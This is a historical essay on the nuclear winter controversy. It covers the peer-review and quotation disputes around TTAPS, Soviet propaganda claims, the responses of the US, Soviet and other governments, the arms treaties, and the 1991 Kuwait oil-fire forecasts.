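According to Seitz, Sagan and his colleagues showed the study to "a chosen few" at the closed meeting in April 1983 instead of sending it through ordinary peer review. The organizers had already paid their public relations agency an $80,000 retainer. Sagan then mailed questionnaires to the nearly 100 participants, picked about two dozen favorable quotations from the replies, and refused to release the transcript. Most of the participants Seitz interviewed did not remember a friendly reception or a consensus.

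TTAPS defended their peer review in a letter to the Wall Street Journal in December 1986. They had a good case, because about a hundred scientists and then a leading journal had reviewed the paper, which is more review than most papers get. Seitz's own article lends them some support. He complained that a sentence Sagan had quoted in Foreign Affairs, from a draft of the biologists' companion paper, had "failed to pass peer review and never appeared in Science", so the journal was evidently reviewing what it printed.

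Seitz had a stronger case about access. The Science paper left many of the details to a 136-page document, which it cited only as "in preparation" and which was still unpublished three years later. Specialists could get hold of it, since a longer version had been circulating privately among laboratories for months before Livermore finished its study. The TTAPS work had been reviewed, but an ordinary reader of Science could not check the calculation.

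### What the public heard

The sentence that disappeared from the biologists' paper shows how the public claims differed from the published ones. In Foreign Affairs, Sagan quoted the paper as saying that almost any realistic war between the superpowers was likely to cause an extinction event at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs. An extinction event is the loss of a great many species, not necessarily including humans, but "likely" is still a far stronger claim than the published paper's statement that human extinction could not be excluded, or that many species might disappear.

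Ehrlich went further at the Washington conference, saying that after a full-scale war "odds are you can kiss the Northern Hemisphere good-bye". He added that there was "simply no question" that a nuclear war of any size would have catastrophic long-term effects, so there was no need to wait for more research. The TTAPS paper did not support this certainty. It explored several dozen wars because the outcome was uncertain.

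Sagan also treated the National Research Council's cautious report of December 1984 as an endorsement of TTAPS. Jonathan Katz, a physicist who had served on the council's committee, corrected him in a letter to the New York Times, pointing out that the report had stressed "very large uncertainties" in all such calculations. Katz wrote that the problem needed research, not "partisans claiming that it is settled".

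The TTAPS scientists disagreed about whether nuclear winter could cause human extinction. Turco, the paper's lead author, told the New York Times in 1990 that he had never believed nuclear winter alone could wipe out humanity, and called the idea a speculation "of others, including Carl Sagan". He did expect it to end civilization as people knew it. If he had said this as plainly in 1983, the public would have had a much better idea of which claims were based on calculations.

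Seitz overstated the case in the other direction. He wrote that by 1986 the predicted cooling had shrunk so much that temperatures would be warmer than the cool months in Palm Beach. He reported that Schneider now expected July temperatures in the American interior to be above 50°F (10°C) after a severe war, and concluded that this was hard to distinguish from the coolest days of summer. But 50°F is about 25°F (14°C) below Iowa's normal July average and far too cold for corn.

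### Quotations that came through Seitz

Seitz mocked Sagan for offering testimonials instead of evidence, but he also used testimonials against Sagan, quoting some of the most famous physicists in America. Writers still repeat these quotations, often citing no source earlier than Seitz. Martin wrote to most of the people quoted and asked whether they had said what Seitz attributed to them.

| Scientist | Words that Seitz printed | What other evidence there is |
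| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeman Dyson | "an absolutely atrocious piece of science" | Dyson did not believe he had said it but could not prove it; Martin thought Dyson's 1988 book seemed to confirm the opinion |
| Richard Feynman | "I really don't think these guys know what they're talking about" | Feynman could not remember whether the words were exact |
| Victor Weisskopf | "The science is terrible" | Weisskopf did not remember saying this and preferred "unreliable"; he thought nuclear winter unproved but plausible |
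| Jonathan Katz | "Humbug" | Katz confirmed it |
| Michael McElroy | "They stacked the deck" | McElroy did not answer Martin's letter |
| George Rathjens | "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory" | Seitz's article names no printed original; Rathjens told the New York Times in 1990 that talk of widespread freezing was "hyperbole" |
| Kerry Emanuel | "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity" | Seitz cites Emanuel's letter in Nature of January 23, 1986 |

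Emanuel's remark is therefore the safest to quote, and Dyson's and Weisskopf's are the riskiest. None of the physicists Martin wrote to was actively researching nuclear winter, so even an accurate quotation shows only that an intelligent physicist was unimpressed by the science.

TTAPS were not scrupulous about quotations either. Seitz, citing Kosta Tsipis of MIT, had reported that a Soviet scientist at the April 1983 meeting called the modelers fools who were "playing with toys". TTAPS replied that nobody had made the remark and that Tsipis "flatly denies the whole thing". But in a memo of January 1987, Tsipis recalled that a Soviet scientist had objected to using climate models as if the war would not disturb the atmosphere. Tsipis thought Seitz had confused the kind of model involved. Because this was hard to explain to newspaper readers, he and Sagan had agreed on a simple denial, which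 Sagan's letter simplified further.

### The Soviet connection

The Soviet government exploited nuclear winter for propaganda. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment written with the intelligence branches of the Defense and Energy departments, described a large and well-coordinated campaign. The campaign mainly targeted the international scientific community, which Moscow hoped would persuade Western publics, and eventually their leaders, to cut weapons. Foreign scientists sometimes arrived at conferences to find that the Soviet organizers had already drafted the final report.

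The assessment harshly criticized Soviet research, which it traced "almost entirely" to American ideas, data and models. Vladimir Aleksandrov, a mathematician whose superiors had moved him into climate research in 1976, had brought two versions of a climate model home from the United States. One run of a simplified version took 40 hours on his Moscow computer, compared with about eight minutes on an American Cray. He and Stenchikov put the equivalent of roughly 700 Tg of smoke into the model, while TTAPS used 100 to 300 Tg. They also treated dust as being as dark as smoke, and assumed that the mixture absorbed all the sunlight instead of a more reasonable 50 to 70 percent. With these inputs, the model produced a temperature drop of about 40°C over the United States.

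This matters for one of Sagan's arguments, that the Soviet work was independent confirmation. Turco told Science that the Soviet work was "very weak" and seriously flawed, though he later retracted his harshest criticisms. Some Soviet scientists also objected. Kirill Kondrat'yev, a specialist in atmospheric particles, suggested that Aleksandrov's conclusions went far beyond what such limited work could justify.

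The CIA's analysts did not treat the theory itself as a Soviet invention, and said they were not judging its validity. They thought the early American models had greatly exaggerated the amount of smoke, but said that even if the early research was wrong by a factor of ten, the cooling might still significantly damage crops in some areas.

The claim that Moscow invented the theory comes mainly from Sergei Tretyakov, deputy head of Russian intelligence in New York before he defected in 2000. Rid (2020) examines the story in *Active Measures*, a history of disinformation. In a 2008 memoir, Tretyakov wrote that the KGB had created "the entire nuclear winter story" to stop NATO from deploying Pershing II missiles. But he had no direct knowledge of this and had heard it from a former KGB official in charge of scientific propaganda, who had good reason to exaggerate her success. Two KGB defectors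 had made a more modest claim in 1985, that Moscow had chosen Aleksandrov to exaggerate nuclear winter.

The order of events is also evidence against a Soviet origin. Crutzen and Birks published their calculation of the smoke in 1982. Soviet work on nuclear winter began only in 1983, and the CIA thought Aleksandrov probably got his inputs at the April meeting in Massachusetts. *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (Goure 1985), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, also found that Soviet scientists had borrowed from the two Western papers. Rid concludes that the theory developed among American climate researchers, that Sagan and other American scientists made it famous, and that the Soviet attempt to take over the debate largely failed.

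Even a successful KGB plot would not have made the physics false. Livermore's scientists checked the idea themselves and found a large cooling. The Soviet authorities also did not welcome everyone who spread the warning. According to ISSF, Vladimir Brodsky, a dissident in Moscow, used nuclear winter in demonstrations against the arms race, and the government tried him for "aggravated hooliganism".

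The claim that the KGB invented nuclear winter has persisted anyway. Ridley, a British science writer, repeated it in a column for The Times. In 2025 the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream* stated it as fact and warned that Russia was about to revive the theme for American audiences. The warning may well have been right, since a government can make propaganda out of an idea it did not invent, even a true one.

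Aleksandrov's disappearance has helped sustain suspicion. He vanished around the end of March 1985, during a trip to Spain for a conference on nuclear-free zones in Córdoba. Accounts differ on whether his last visit to the Soviet embassy in Madrid came before or after his talk. He left his passport in a hotel garbage can, and the Soviet government waited 108 days before asking the Spanish police to investigate. Soviet media later blamed Western intelligence, and the director of the CIA told Senator Edward Kennedy that his agency knew nothing. An American scientist recalled that colleagues had been privately pressing Aleksandrov to moderate his claims and that he was beginning to do so. Nobody has explained the disappearance, and it is not evidence for any view of the theory.

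### Each side's claim to be the scientific one

Martin thought the two camps behaved in much the same way, each calling its own position science and its opponents' position politics. Supporters of the theory had the backing of the journals and expert committees, so they gained by keeping politics out of the discussion. Critics had less standing, and most had not built their own models, so a few, above all Seitz, attacked the motives behind the research. Martin had seen the same pattern in disputes over nuclear power, pesticides and fluoride in drinking water.

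Turco's reply to Seitz fits this description. He called Seitz "actually a stock investment consultant" who was now dabbling in atmospheric physics, and wrote that Seitz was not the main author of any peer-reviewed scientific work. TTAPS, by contrast, had won an award from the American Physical Society together with Crutzen and Birks. Martin checked and found that Seitz had a faculty appointment at Harvard, had been director of technology assessment at the investment firm, and had been the main author of peer-reviewed work. Turco was still dismissing critics this way in 1990, when he called Rathjens and Seitz "nonspecialists with political axes to grind". That was a poor answer to Rathjens, whose estimate was by then only about 1°C below the bottom of Turco's range.

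The camps also disagreed about the burden of proof. Supporters thought a serious possibility was enough, while critics wanted a high degree of certainty. Seitz quoted Sagan's own call for higher standards of evidence against him. The demand for certainty can be just as political. The CIA expected Soviet officials to demand a standard of proof that nobody could meet if nuclear winter ever conflicted with Soviet military doctrine.

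Martin deliberately did not judge who was right about the climate. That let him describe both sides' tactics with equal detachment, but it also makes the dispute look more even than it was. Researchers could test whether ocean heat would soften the cooling and whether smoke would block sunlight, and both turned out to be true. Motives help explain why TTAPS featured the land temperatures and why Seitz wrote about Palm Beach, but the arguments over temperature progressed only when somebody ran a better model.

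Scouras and colleagues observed in 2024 that people's views on nuclear winter tend to follow their views on deterrence, and they cited the mixing of science and politics as one reason interest in the subject faded. The exceptions deserve more attention. Rathjens wanted fewer nuclear weapons but thought the forecasts of widespread freezing were exaggerated. MacCracken, who worked for a laboratory that designed the weapons, calculated that using them could chill whole continents. Neither had an obvious political reason to reach his conclusion, and both conclusions have held up better than Sagan's talk of extinction or Seitz's announcement that the theory was dead.

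## What governments did with the nuclear winter findings

In November 1983, weeks after Sagan's conference, the United States began to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Four years later it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to destroy them, and in 1991 the two countries agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads by about half. Some nuclear winter scientists have claimed part of the credit. Reagan and Gorbachev both mentioned the warning in public, but it is hard to find a decision that either government made differently because of it.

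### Congress asks and the Pentagon answers

In September 1982, a House subcommittee responded to Crutzen and Birks's paper by holding a hearing on the environmental effects of nuclear war. Scouras and colleagues list further testimony by Sagan, other researchers and their critics in 1984 and 1985. Congress also passed laws that ordered the secretary of defense to review the science and its implications for policy, made the department redo its report the next year, and required the administration to hold talks with the Soviet Union about joint studies.

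The theory surprised the Pentagon's nuclear experts. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's adviser on nuclear weapons admitted that the department, and scientists in general, "ought to be a bit chagrined" at having missed the effects of smoke. In February 1984 the Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied weapons effects for the Pentagon, prepared a briefing that warned of "serious potential for severe consequences" from a large war. One chart labeled the cooling "atmospheric trauma". The National Security Archive published the briefing in 2022 and, in 2024, the Livermore study of August 1983, which had also found that smoke could cause severe cooling.

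These papers show that the government's own specialists took the danger seriously enough to start research within months, so ignorance cannot explain why policy stayed the same. They do not prove that officials privately believed what they played down in public. Both documents were unclassified, and MacCracken presented similar findings at a conference in Sicily in the same month as the Livermore study. The Defense Nuclear Agency also wrote of "very large uncertainties", which the Pentagon stressed in public.

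Weinberger (1985) gave Congress the official answer that March in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*. He accepted that a major war might lower temperatures over at least the northern middle latitudes, but wrote that the size and length of the cooling, and whether it would matter as much as the direct destruction, were "beyond our ability to predict, even in gross terms". He concluded that the possibility only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which the United States already did through deterrence. He therefore considered existing policy, including missile defense, "fundamentally sound". He added that the United States had already reduced the number and total yield of its weapons, but those reductions had begun in the 1960s and were not a response to the nuclear winter findings.

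Some reporters made this sound like a much larger concession. According to the transcript of a Retro Report documentary, NBC told viewers that the Pentagon had accepted the theory as valid. The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study* reported that the department had acknowledged a possible "civilization-ending deep freeze". The journal Nature described the Pentagon's position more accurately in its headline, "Pentagon says yes, it may happen, but 'so what?'"

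The Los Angeles Times headline referred to a clash between Sagan and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, before two House subcommittees on March 14, 1985. Sagan said he would give the report a D, or perhaps a C minus, if a graduate student had written it, and complained that it left out food production, plants, animals and society. Perle replied that he had heard no science from Sagan, only "a shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement", and said the best assurance against a nuclear winter was an effective deterrent. He also rejected Sagan's proposal for joint American and Soviet research, saying that Soviet scientists let politics taint their findings.

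Perle's argument is reasonable but incomplete. Someone who believes that a strong arsenal prevents nuclear war has no reason to give up the arsenal on learning that the war would be worse than expected. But the argument applies equally to any finding, however terrible, and it doesn't address how much damage a war would do if deterrence failed. A government could keep its deterrent and still ask whether it needed so many warheads aimed at targets in or near cities.

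Senator William Cohen, the Maine Republican who had requested the report, complained that Weinberger had not discussed how nuclear winter might affect military operations. He doubted that 17 pages could hold the evaluation he had asked for. Even George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, called the report "mostly mush".

War planners ignored smoke for the rest of the decade. Harold Brode, a physicist whose research TTAPS had cited, was trying to make predictions of fire damage as reliable as those of blast damage, and by the late 1980s he had models that planners could have used. Military officials turned them down, partly because of the cost but mainly because they could already plan for the destruction they wanted by counting blast alone. Without calculating the fires, they could not calculate the smoke. Rueter and Kalil noted in 1991 that the Pentagon still wanted large warheads, such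 as those on the MX, and still planned to attack cities. A serious effort to shrink the war plans began in the late 1980s, but the National Security Archive does not connect it with nuclear winter.

Officials who expected a nuclear winter would also have had to rethink civil defense, because people leaving their shelters would have faced failed harvests. Consultants raised this problem in a 1985 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency. The study, which the Los Angeles Times described in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, did not represent official policy. A spokesman for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which ran civil defense, told the newspaper that his agency "has not gone into the long-range implications".

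### A small research program

The government did pay for research. The White House asked the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to draw up a plan, and an interagency committee discussed spending $50 million over five years. The agencies eventually added $2 million for fiscal year 1986 to the $3.5 million they had already planned, and made no commitment for later years. Congress gave missile defense about $2.7 billion for the same year. Science reported in 1985 that officials were reluctant to take the money from existing programs and that Keyworth did not press them very hard.

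In March 1986 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed nuclear winter and called it a plausible theory with many uncertainties about war scenarios, fires and climate models. According to a summary of its report, the GAO found no consensus on what the theory meant for defense policy and wanted more analysis. It listed the criticisms of the TTAPS paper but credited the group with drawing attention to a potentially important phenomenon.

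The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy objected that the GAO was giving the theory more validity than it deserved. It suggested a change of tone and asked the GAO to delete the discussion of funding options. The GAO refused both requests.

Two years later, a government committee of agricultural and weather experts produced one of the grimmest official assessments when it reviewed SCOPE's volume on food and ecology for the Department of Agriculture. The committee ran its own simulations of corn and soybeans and found a high chance of complete crop failure as far south as 36 degrees north, about the latitude of Nashville, if temperatures fell by 15°C for even one month of the growing season. It called SCOPE's method sound and thought SCOPE's worst case might be "a gross underestimation of the likely effects".

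The National Security Archive treats this review as official support for nuclear winter. The review strongly supports SCOPE's claim about hunger but gives less support to the climate forecasts, because the experts assumed the drop in temperature. They also thought SCOPE had said too little about damage not caused by smoke, such as the loss of dams that supply irrigation water. The White House seems not to have publicized the review, and it went unnoticed at the time.

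### Reagan's remarks

Reagan spoke of nuclear winter at least twice. In February 1984 Neil Kinnock, the British Labour leader, raised the subject during a visit to the White House, and Reagan acknowledged that it was "theoretically possible". The American record of the meeting was secret, so he was not speaking for the press, but a polite concession to a guest is weak evidence that he believed it.

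Reagan's better-known remark about nuclear winter comes from an Oval Office interview on February 11, 1985. He said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war could have no victor "because we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". He called nuclear winter "possible". He recalled the year in the 1800s when a volcano had brought snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange might do if one volcano could do that.

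Retro Report's documentary quotes Reagan's remark about nuclear winter, then cuts to the physicist Frank von Hippel discussing Gorbachev and to Reagan and Gorbachev signing a treaty. The full transcript from the Reagan Library (1985) gives a different impression. A reporter asked whether Reagan wanted missile defense to protect the whole country or only American missile sites. Reagan answered that he wanted to stop all or most of the incoming warheads, and used nuclear winter to explain why protecting the sites would not be enough. His next sentence was about the advantages of a defensive weapon.

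Earlier in the interview, a reporter asked Reagan whether he would give up missile defense if the Soviets agreed to the deep reductions he had proposed, and he said no. Missile defense was the main obstacle to a treaty for the next two years. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel 2013), the Soviets offered deep cuts only if the United States kept within the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, and the administration refused to accept any constraint. So in the clearest case of an American president using nuclear winter to argue about policy, he was supporting the program that was holding up the cuts.

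Reagan held strong views about nuclear war before TTAPS. In a radio address in April 1982, he said that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In October 1983 he watched an advance copy of The Day After, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. Nuclear winter may have added to these fears, but he was already calling for large reductions in nuclear weapons, so any claim that it changed his mind has to specify what changed.

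### What Soviet leaders said and believed

The Soviet government publicly held that scientists had adequately proved nuclear winter and that it would be a disaster for all humanity. Officials cited nuclear winter to argue against the American idea of a limited nuclear war. Leon Goure, who studied Soviet writings on the subject for the Pentagon, told Congress that the only lesson in Soviet sources was that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. He found no public sign that nuclear winter had influenced Soviet strategy or civil defense.

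The CIA and its partner agencies had a recent defector to question and believed they understood the research fairly well, but they wrote in the CIA's 1984 assessment that Soviet leaders' "private, personal perceptions" were unknown. They expected no change in Soviet weapons programs because the evidence was not yet convincing.

The Soviet scientist Vitalii Tsygichko later said that Soviet military experts had reached similar conclusions in the 1970s. If so, Soviet planners knew about the danger long before Sagan did but kept adding weapons.

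Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, three months after the CIA's assessment. He had a direct source of information on nuclear winter in Evgeni Velikhov, a close adviser who had joined the 1983 Washington conference by satellite. Velikhov chaired a committee of Soviet scientists against the nuclear threat. One of his deputies, the physicist Sergei Kapitsa, had discussed nuclear winter on American television from Moscow. Another, Roald Sagdeev, directed the Soviet space research institute.

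Von Hippel worked with these men and describes their achievements in some detail. Velikhov and Sagdeev advised Gorbachev that decoys and other countermeasures would defeat missile defenses and cost far less than a matching Soviet program, and Gorbachev phased out most of the Soviet programs he had inherited. When he stopped Soviet nuclear tests in July 1985, Velikhov invited American seismologists to set up instruments near the test site to verify the halt. Some members of the Politburo objected, and Velikhov told Gorbachev that the Americans were already there. Von Hippel's account discusses nuclear winter only briefly, mostly to describe Kapitsa noticing that Byron's poem "Darkness" dates from the cold summer of 1816. It does not attribute any of Gorbachev's decisions to nuclear winter.

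The best evidence on the other side comes from Gorbachev. In September 2000 a reporter asked him about his steps to reverse the arms race and whether the environment needed equally daring ones. He replied, according to Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000), that Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear war would bring a nuclear winter "extremely destructive to all life on Earth". He said this knowledge was "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality", to act.

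Gorbachev's statement deserves weight because he made the decisions. He raised nuclear winter without prompting from the reporter, and he had advisers who could have told him about the models. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, the historian Vladislav Zubok quotes a similar recollection from Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, who said that leading scientists had warned of a possible nuclear disaster and that the leadership had understood that disarmament was mandatory. Zubok agrees that the threat of nuclear disaster was an important reason for disarmament.

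But Gorbachev was speaking almost 13 years after signing his first arms treaty with Reagan. By then he led an international environmental organization, and a story in which scientific models persuaded leaders to save the planet suited his message and flattered him. He named no decision that the models had changed, and Shevardnadze spoke of nuclear disaster in general, without mentioning the climate. By 2000 Gorbachev had also lived through the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, and people looking back on a long period of worry often can't tell which cause came first or mattered most.

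The testimony makes it fairly likely that nuclear winter was part of what Gorbachev believed about nuclear war, but it is weak evidence that he would have acted differently without that belief. If the idea did influence him, the version he remembered was the dire one, in which all life on Earth was in danger. Modelers had largely given up that version before he signed any treaty.

### Governments without nuclear weapons

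The nuclear winter findings gave countries without nuclear weapons a new reason to demand a say in nuclear policy, since their people might starve because of a war fought elsewhere. In the Delhi Declaration of January 1985, the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania cited the new studies when they repeated their May 1984 demand that the nuclear powers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

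Australia's government drew a more conservative conclusion, using nuclear winter to argue for keeping the alliance with the United States. Many peace campaigners wanted to close the American bases in Australia because the bases could be targets. The government argued that if Australia could not escape the effects of a northern war by staying out of it, leaving the alliance would bring little safety, and that a loyal ally might have some influence in preventing the war. Its foreign ministry also helped pay for climate simulations by Barrie Pittock and colleagues, who published them in 1989 as a study of "mild nuclear winter effects".

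New Zealand turned away American ships that might carry nuclear weapons, and its alliance with the United States broke down over the issue. Its government then commissioned a study of how a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere would affect the country. The New Zealand Planning Council published the study in 1987. The researchers assumed that no bombs fell on New Zealand, and paid particular attention to the loss of imported fuel, medicines and machinery.

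Australia and New Zealand faced much the same physical danger, but Australia used it as a reason to stay in the American alliance while New Zealand was leaving. Martin wrote in 1988 that people had used the nuclear winter results to promote particular positions on nuclear policy, and both governments did so too. New Zealand's study may still have been the most practical official response anywhere, because it examined how a country could cope.

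### The treaties and their other causes

If nuclear winter contributed to arms reduction, the effect should appear somewhere between late 1983 and 1991. The main events in those years, and a few from just before, were these:

| Date | Event | Bearing on nuclear winter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes that both sides give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles | Two years before the public launch |
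| May 1982 | Reagan proposes to cut ballistic missile warheads by about a third | Before the launch |
| November 1983 | The United States begins to deploy Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe | Weeks after the launch |
| July 1985 | Gorbachev stops Soviet nuclear tests | His science advisers knew the theory |
| October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev discuss abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik, but disagree over missile defense | Both had mentioned abolition as a goal earlier |
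| February 1987 | An adviser urges Gorbachev to stop tying arms cuts to missile defense | The known arguments concern missile defense |
| December 1987 | The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminates 2,611 missiles | Close to Reagan's 1981 proposal |
| July 1991 | The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cuts deployed strategic warheads by about half | Leaves far more than Sagan's threshold |

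The INF Treaty is weak evidence that nuclear winter influenced policy, because its central idea predated the theory. The main change between 1981 and 1987 was that the Soviet Union accepted that idea. The treaty also required the superpowers to destroy missiles but let them keep the nuclear warheads.

Von Hippel gives a fairly specific account of why Gorbachev separated the two issues, and none of the reasons concerns the climate. American critics such as the physicist Richard Garwin had weakened support for missile defense, and Congress had limited the program to research and development, which made it look less threatening. Alexander Yakovlev, a key adviser, then wrote the memo of February 1987 urging Gorbachev to separate the issues. Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist whom Gorbachev had just released from exile, was arguing publicly that missile defense would collapse under its own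 weight. Gorbachev quickly agreed to Yakovlev's proposal.

Several broader causes help explain why the two governments wanted a treaty at all. Gorbachev wanted to reform his country and needed calmer relations with the West to do it. Western estimates put Soviet military spending at around 15 percent of the economy or more. Nuclear missiles accounted for only part of that, so economics explains his wish to end the arms race better than it explains any particular limit on missiles. Zubok thinks the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons influenced both Gorbachev's leadership and the Reagan administration. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and by 1985 he thought he could negotiate from a position of strength.

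Nuclear winter could still have had an influence through these causes. Activists used it in their campaigns, and it may have made Gorbachev more willing to take risks for an agreement. But the freeze campaign and Reagan's proposals both came before Sagan's announcement, so nuclear winter could at most have strengthened existing pressures.

Warhead totals don't show any early effect either. By the usual later estimates, which are higher than Sagan's figures, the world's stockpile kept growing after 1983 and peaked in 1986 at about 70,000 weapons. Most of that growth was Soviet, while Soviet officials were telling the world that scientists had proved nuclear winter. The total had fallen to roughly 55,000 by 1991. START allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules. The combined limit was six times the top of Sagan's range for the threshold, so the negotiators were clearly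 not trying to get below it.

### What the historians conclude

Scouras and colleagues reach the most negative verdict, that the debate had "essentially no policy impact". They found "no definitive evidence" that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s, and they consider it particularly speculative to call it a major factor in ending the Cold War. They reviewed many scientific studies, policy papers and government reports, but did not search for classified material. Most of their sources were American, so their conclusion is better supported for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

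Rueter and Kalil's 1991 review of how hawks and doves used the theory suggests that the findings had little influence because they changed few minds. The review also lists several then-recent books on nuclear strategy that did not discuss nuclear winter. One was Weinberger's memoir of his years at the Pentagon, although he had signed the department's report on the subject.

The historian Lawrence Badash wrote the fullest account, *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), which the National Security Archive draws on throughout its own account. Badash called the Pentagon's report "cheeky" for insisting that policy needed no change even if the theory was right. He described the Soviet effort as "limited capabilities, constrained efforts, and minimal results". In his account, both governments gave the subject a good deal of attention but did not let it affect their plans.

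Paul Rubinson is the most favorable of the four. He argues that historians have been too quick to dismiss nuclear winter as a political movement, and that it influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons and found an audience in the Soviet Union. This is compatible with the other verdicts, because a theory can change what Congress debates without changing how many warheads a treaty allows. There is good evidence that nuclear winter influenced the debate. Representative Timothy Wirth, for example, concluded from it that "we shouldn't build more, but we should build less", though Congress did not impose that conclusion on the administration.

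Better evidence could still overturn the negative verdicts. Any of the following would help:

- A document from the time, such as Politburo minutes or a White House memo, in which someone with influence over a decision gives the climate as a reason to change position.
- A change in a negotiating position soon after leaders discussed the theory, on a point that cost, missile defense or public pressure does not explain.
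- A policy that makes sense mainly as protection against nuclear winter, such as removing targets near cities from the war plans or setting a limit on warheads near Sagan's threshold.

The documents may exist, since the Reagan Library has a guide to its files on nuclear winter and historians have published many records of Gorbachev's discussions with his advisers. But the known treaties and war plans contain no policy of the third kind. That is evidence against a large influence but little evidence against a small one, because a leader who had become somewhat more afraid of nuclear war could have signed the same treaties.

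### Did Sagan's demand help the moderates?

Sagan's call to cut arsenals by more than 90 percent could have had a radical flank effect in either direction, by making a freeze or a 50 percent cut look modest or by giving officials an excuse to dismiss the whole subject as disarmament propaganda.

There is little sign that Sagan's proposal had the helpful effect. The House had passed its freeze resolution five months before his article appeared in Parade, and the Senate voted down a freeze at the end of October 1983, as he was presenting his case. No participant in the later negotiations is known to have defended a 50 percent cut as the reasonable alternative to his proposal. Gorbachev went further than Sagan in January 1986, when he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000, and he and Reagan discussed abolition at Reykjavik that October. If an extreme proposal made the INF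 Treaty look moderate, it was more likely abolition than Sagan's proposal.

There is more evidence for the harmful effect. Some members of the Reagan administration saw the theory as an attempt to promote arms control. Perle answered Sagan by attacking his politics. Romero, the RAND analyst, worried as early as 1984 that the political atmosphere might prevent sober study of what nuclear winter meant for policy. Scouras and colleagues think the theory might have influenced policy more if there had been a certain remedy other than eliminating most nuclear weapons, which officials readily dismissed as impractical or dangerous. They also think Sagan's public campaign gave some officials an easy excuse to ignore the science.

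Sagan's demands gave the administration an excuse for doing little, but they may not have been the cause, since it was hardly more receptive to people who asked for much less. Cohen, a Republican senator, asked for a thorough evaluation and received 17 pages. When the GAO recommended further analysis, the White House complained about its tone. Brode offered military planners a better way to calculate fire damage without calling for disarmament, and they declined. The National Academy's 1975 warning about ozone, which involved no celebrity and no proposal to cut arsenals, isn't known to have changed any war plans either.

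Sagan's fame also drew much of the attention Congress gave the subject, so a quieter campaign might have led to fewer hearings and even less research. Officials who disliked the theory used his politics against it, but their treatment of Cohen and the GAO suggests that a more moderate messenger would not have persuaded them.

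## The Kuwait oil fires and the scientists' standing after the Cold War

In January 1991, as an American-led coalition fought to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, Sagan warned on television that smoke from burning oil wells could ruin harvests across South Asia. The next month Iraqi troops set hundreds of wells on fire, but the harvest failures he had warned of did not happen. Critics had accused the nuclear winter scientists of exaggeration since 1983, and they could check this forecast against events, which they could not do with forecasts about a war that had not happened.

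### The forecasts of January 1991

In the autumn of 1990, Iraq threatened to burn all 363 of Kuwait's producing wells. In *Soot clouds over Islam*, Sagan and Turco (1991) argued that nobody could quickly cap that many wells in a war zone, so the fires would burn for months, perhaps a year. Sunlight would warm the smoke and make it rise higher, as in the Los Alamos simulations, an effect called self-lofting. The smoke might cover all of South Asia or even, in some circumstances, 20 to 40 percent of the Northern Hemisphere. They expected the areas beneath it to have less sunlight, more droughts, and frosts in spring and summer.

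The essay attached many conditions to its warning and defended it on the grounds that military planners should consider even a remote danger if it is serious enough. It also advised Iraq to reconsider burning the wells, the coalition to avoid bombing large numbers of oil facilities, and industrial countries to begin giving up oil.

Most of the conditions went unmentioned on television. On January 22, according to Discover (1992), Sagan told ABC's Nightline that the net effects "will be very similar" to those of the Tambora eruption, which caused crop failures in 1816. For South Asia, he said, this "seems to be in the cards". Singer, who had attacked TTAPS in 1985, disagreed with him on the program and expected rain to remove the smoke within days. Turco later complained to Discover that on television "all the contingencies get dropped out", which is a fair description of the medium, although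 Sagan chose the words "in the cards" himself.

It is mostly unfair to say, as people sometimes do, that the group predicted a nuclear winter in Kuwait. *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire* (Roylance, 1991) reported that the disruption would be far less serious than a nuclear winter, and that other scientists were calling it a "Saddam autumn". Birks told the newspaper that the climate would change significantly only if 300 to 500 high-pressure wells caught fire. Crutzen was less careful, and TIME's *The Deadly Plumes of War* quoted him warning of "a nuclear-winter-like situation".

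Other experts were confident that nothing like this would happen. A week before Sagan's broadcast, *‘Nuclear Winter’ Fears Unfounded* in the Los Angeles Times quoted Larry Flak, an oil engineer who expected at most 1 to 2 million barrels to burn each day.

### What the aircraft found

The retreating Iraqi army damaged or destroyed 749 wells, storage tanks and refineries and set fire to 610 of them. Hobbs and Radke, in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, reported measurements from two research aircraft that flew through the smoke between May 16 and June 12. The fires were burning about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day. Firefighters put out the last fire on November 6, more than eight months after most of the fires began.

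So the fires easily met the forecasters' conditions. More wells burned than Sagan and Turco had assumed, they consumed more than twice as much oil as Birks had thought necessary, and they burned through the growing season. The forecasts failed because the smoke did not behave as the forecasters had expected.

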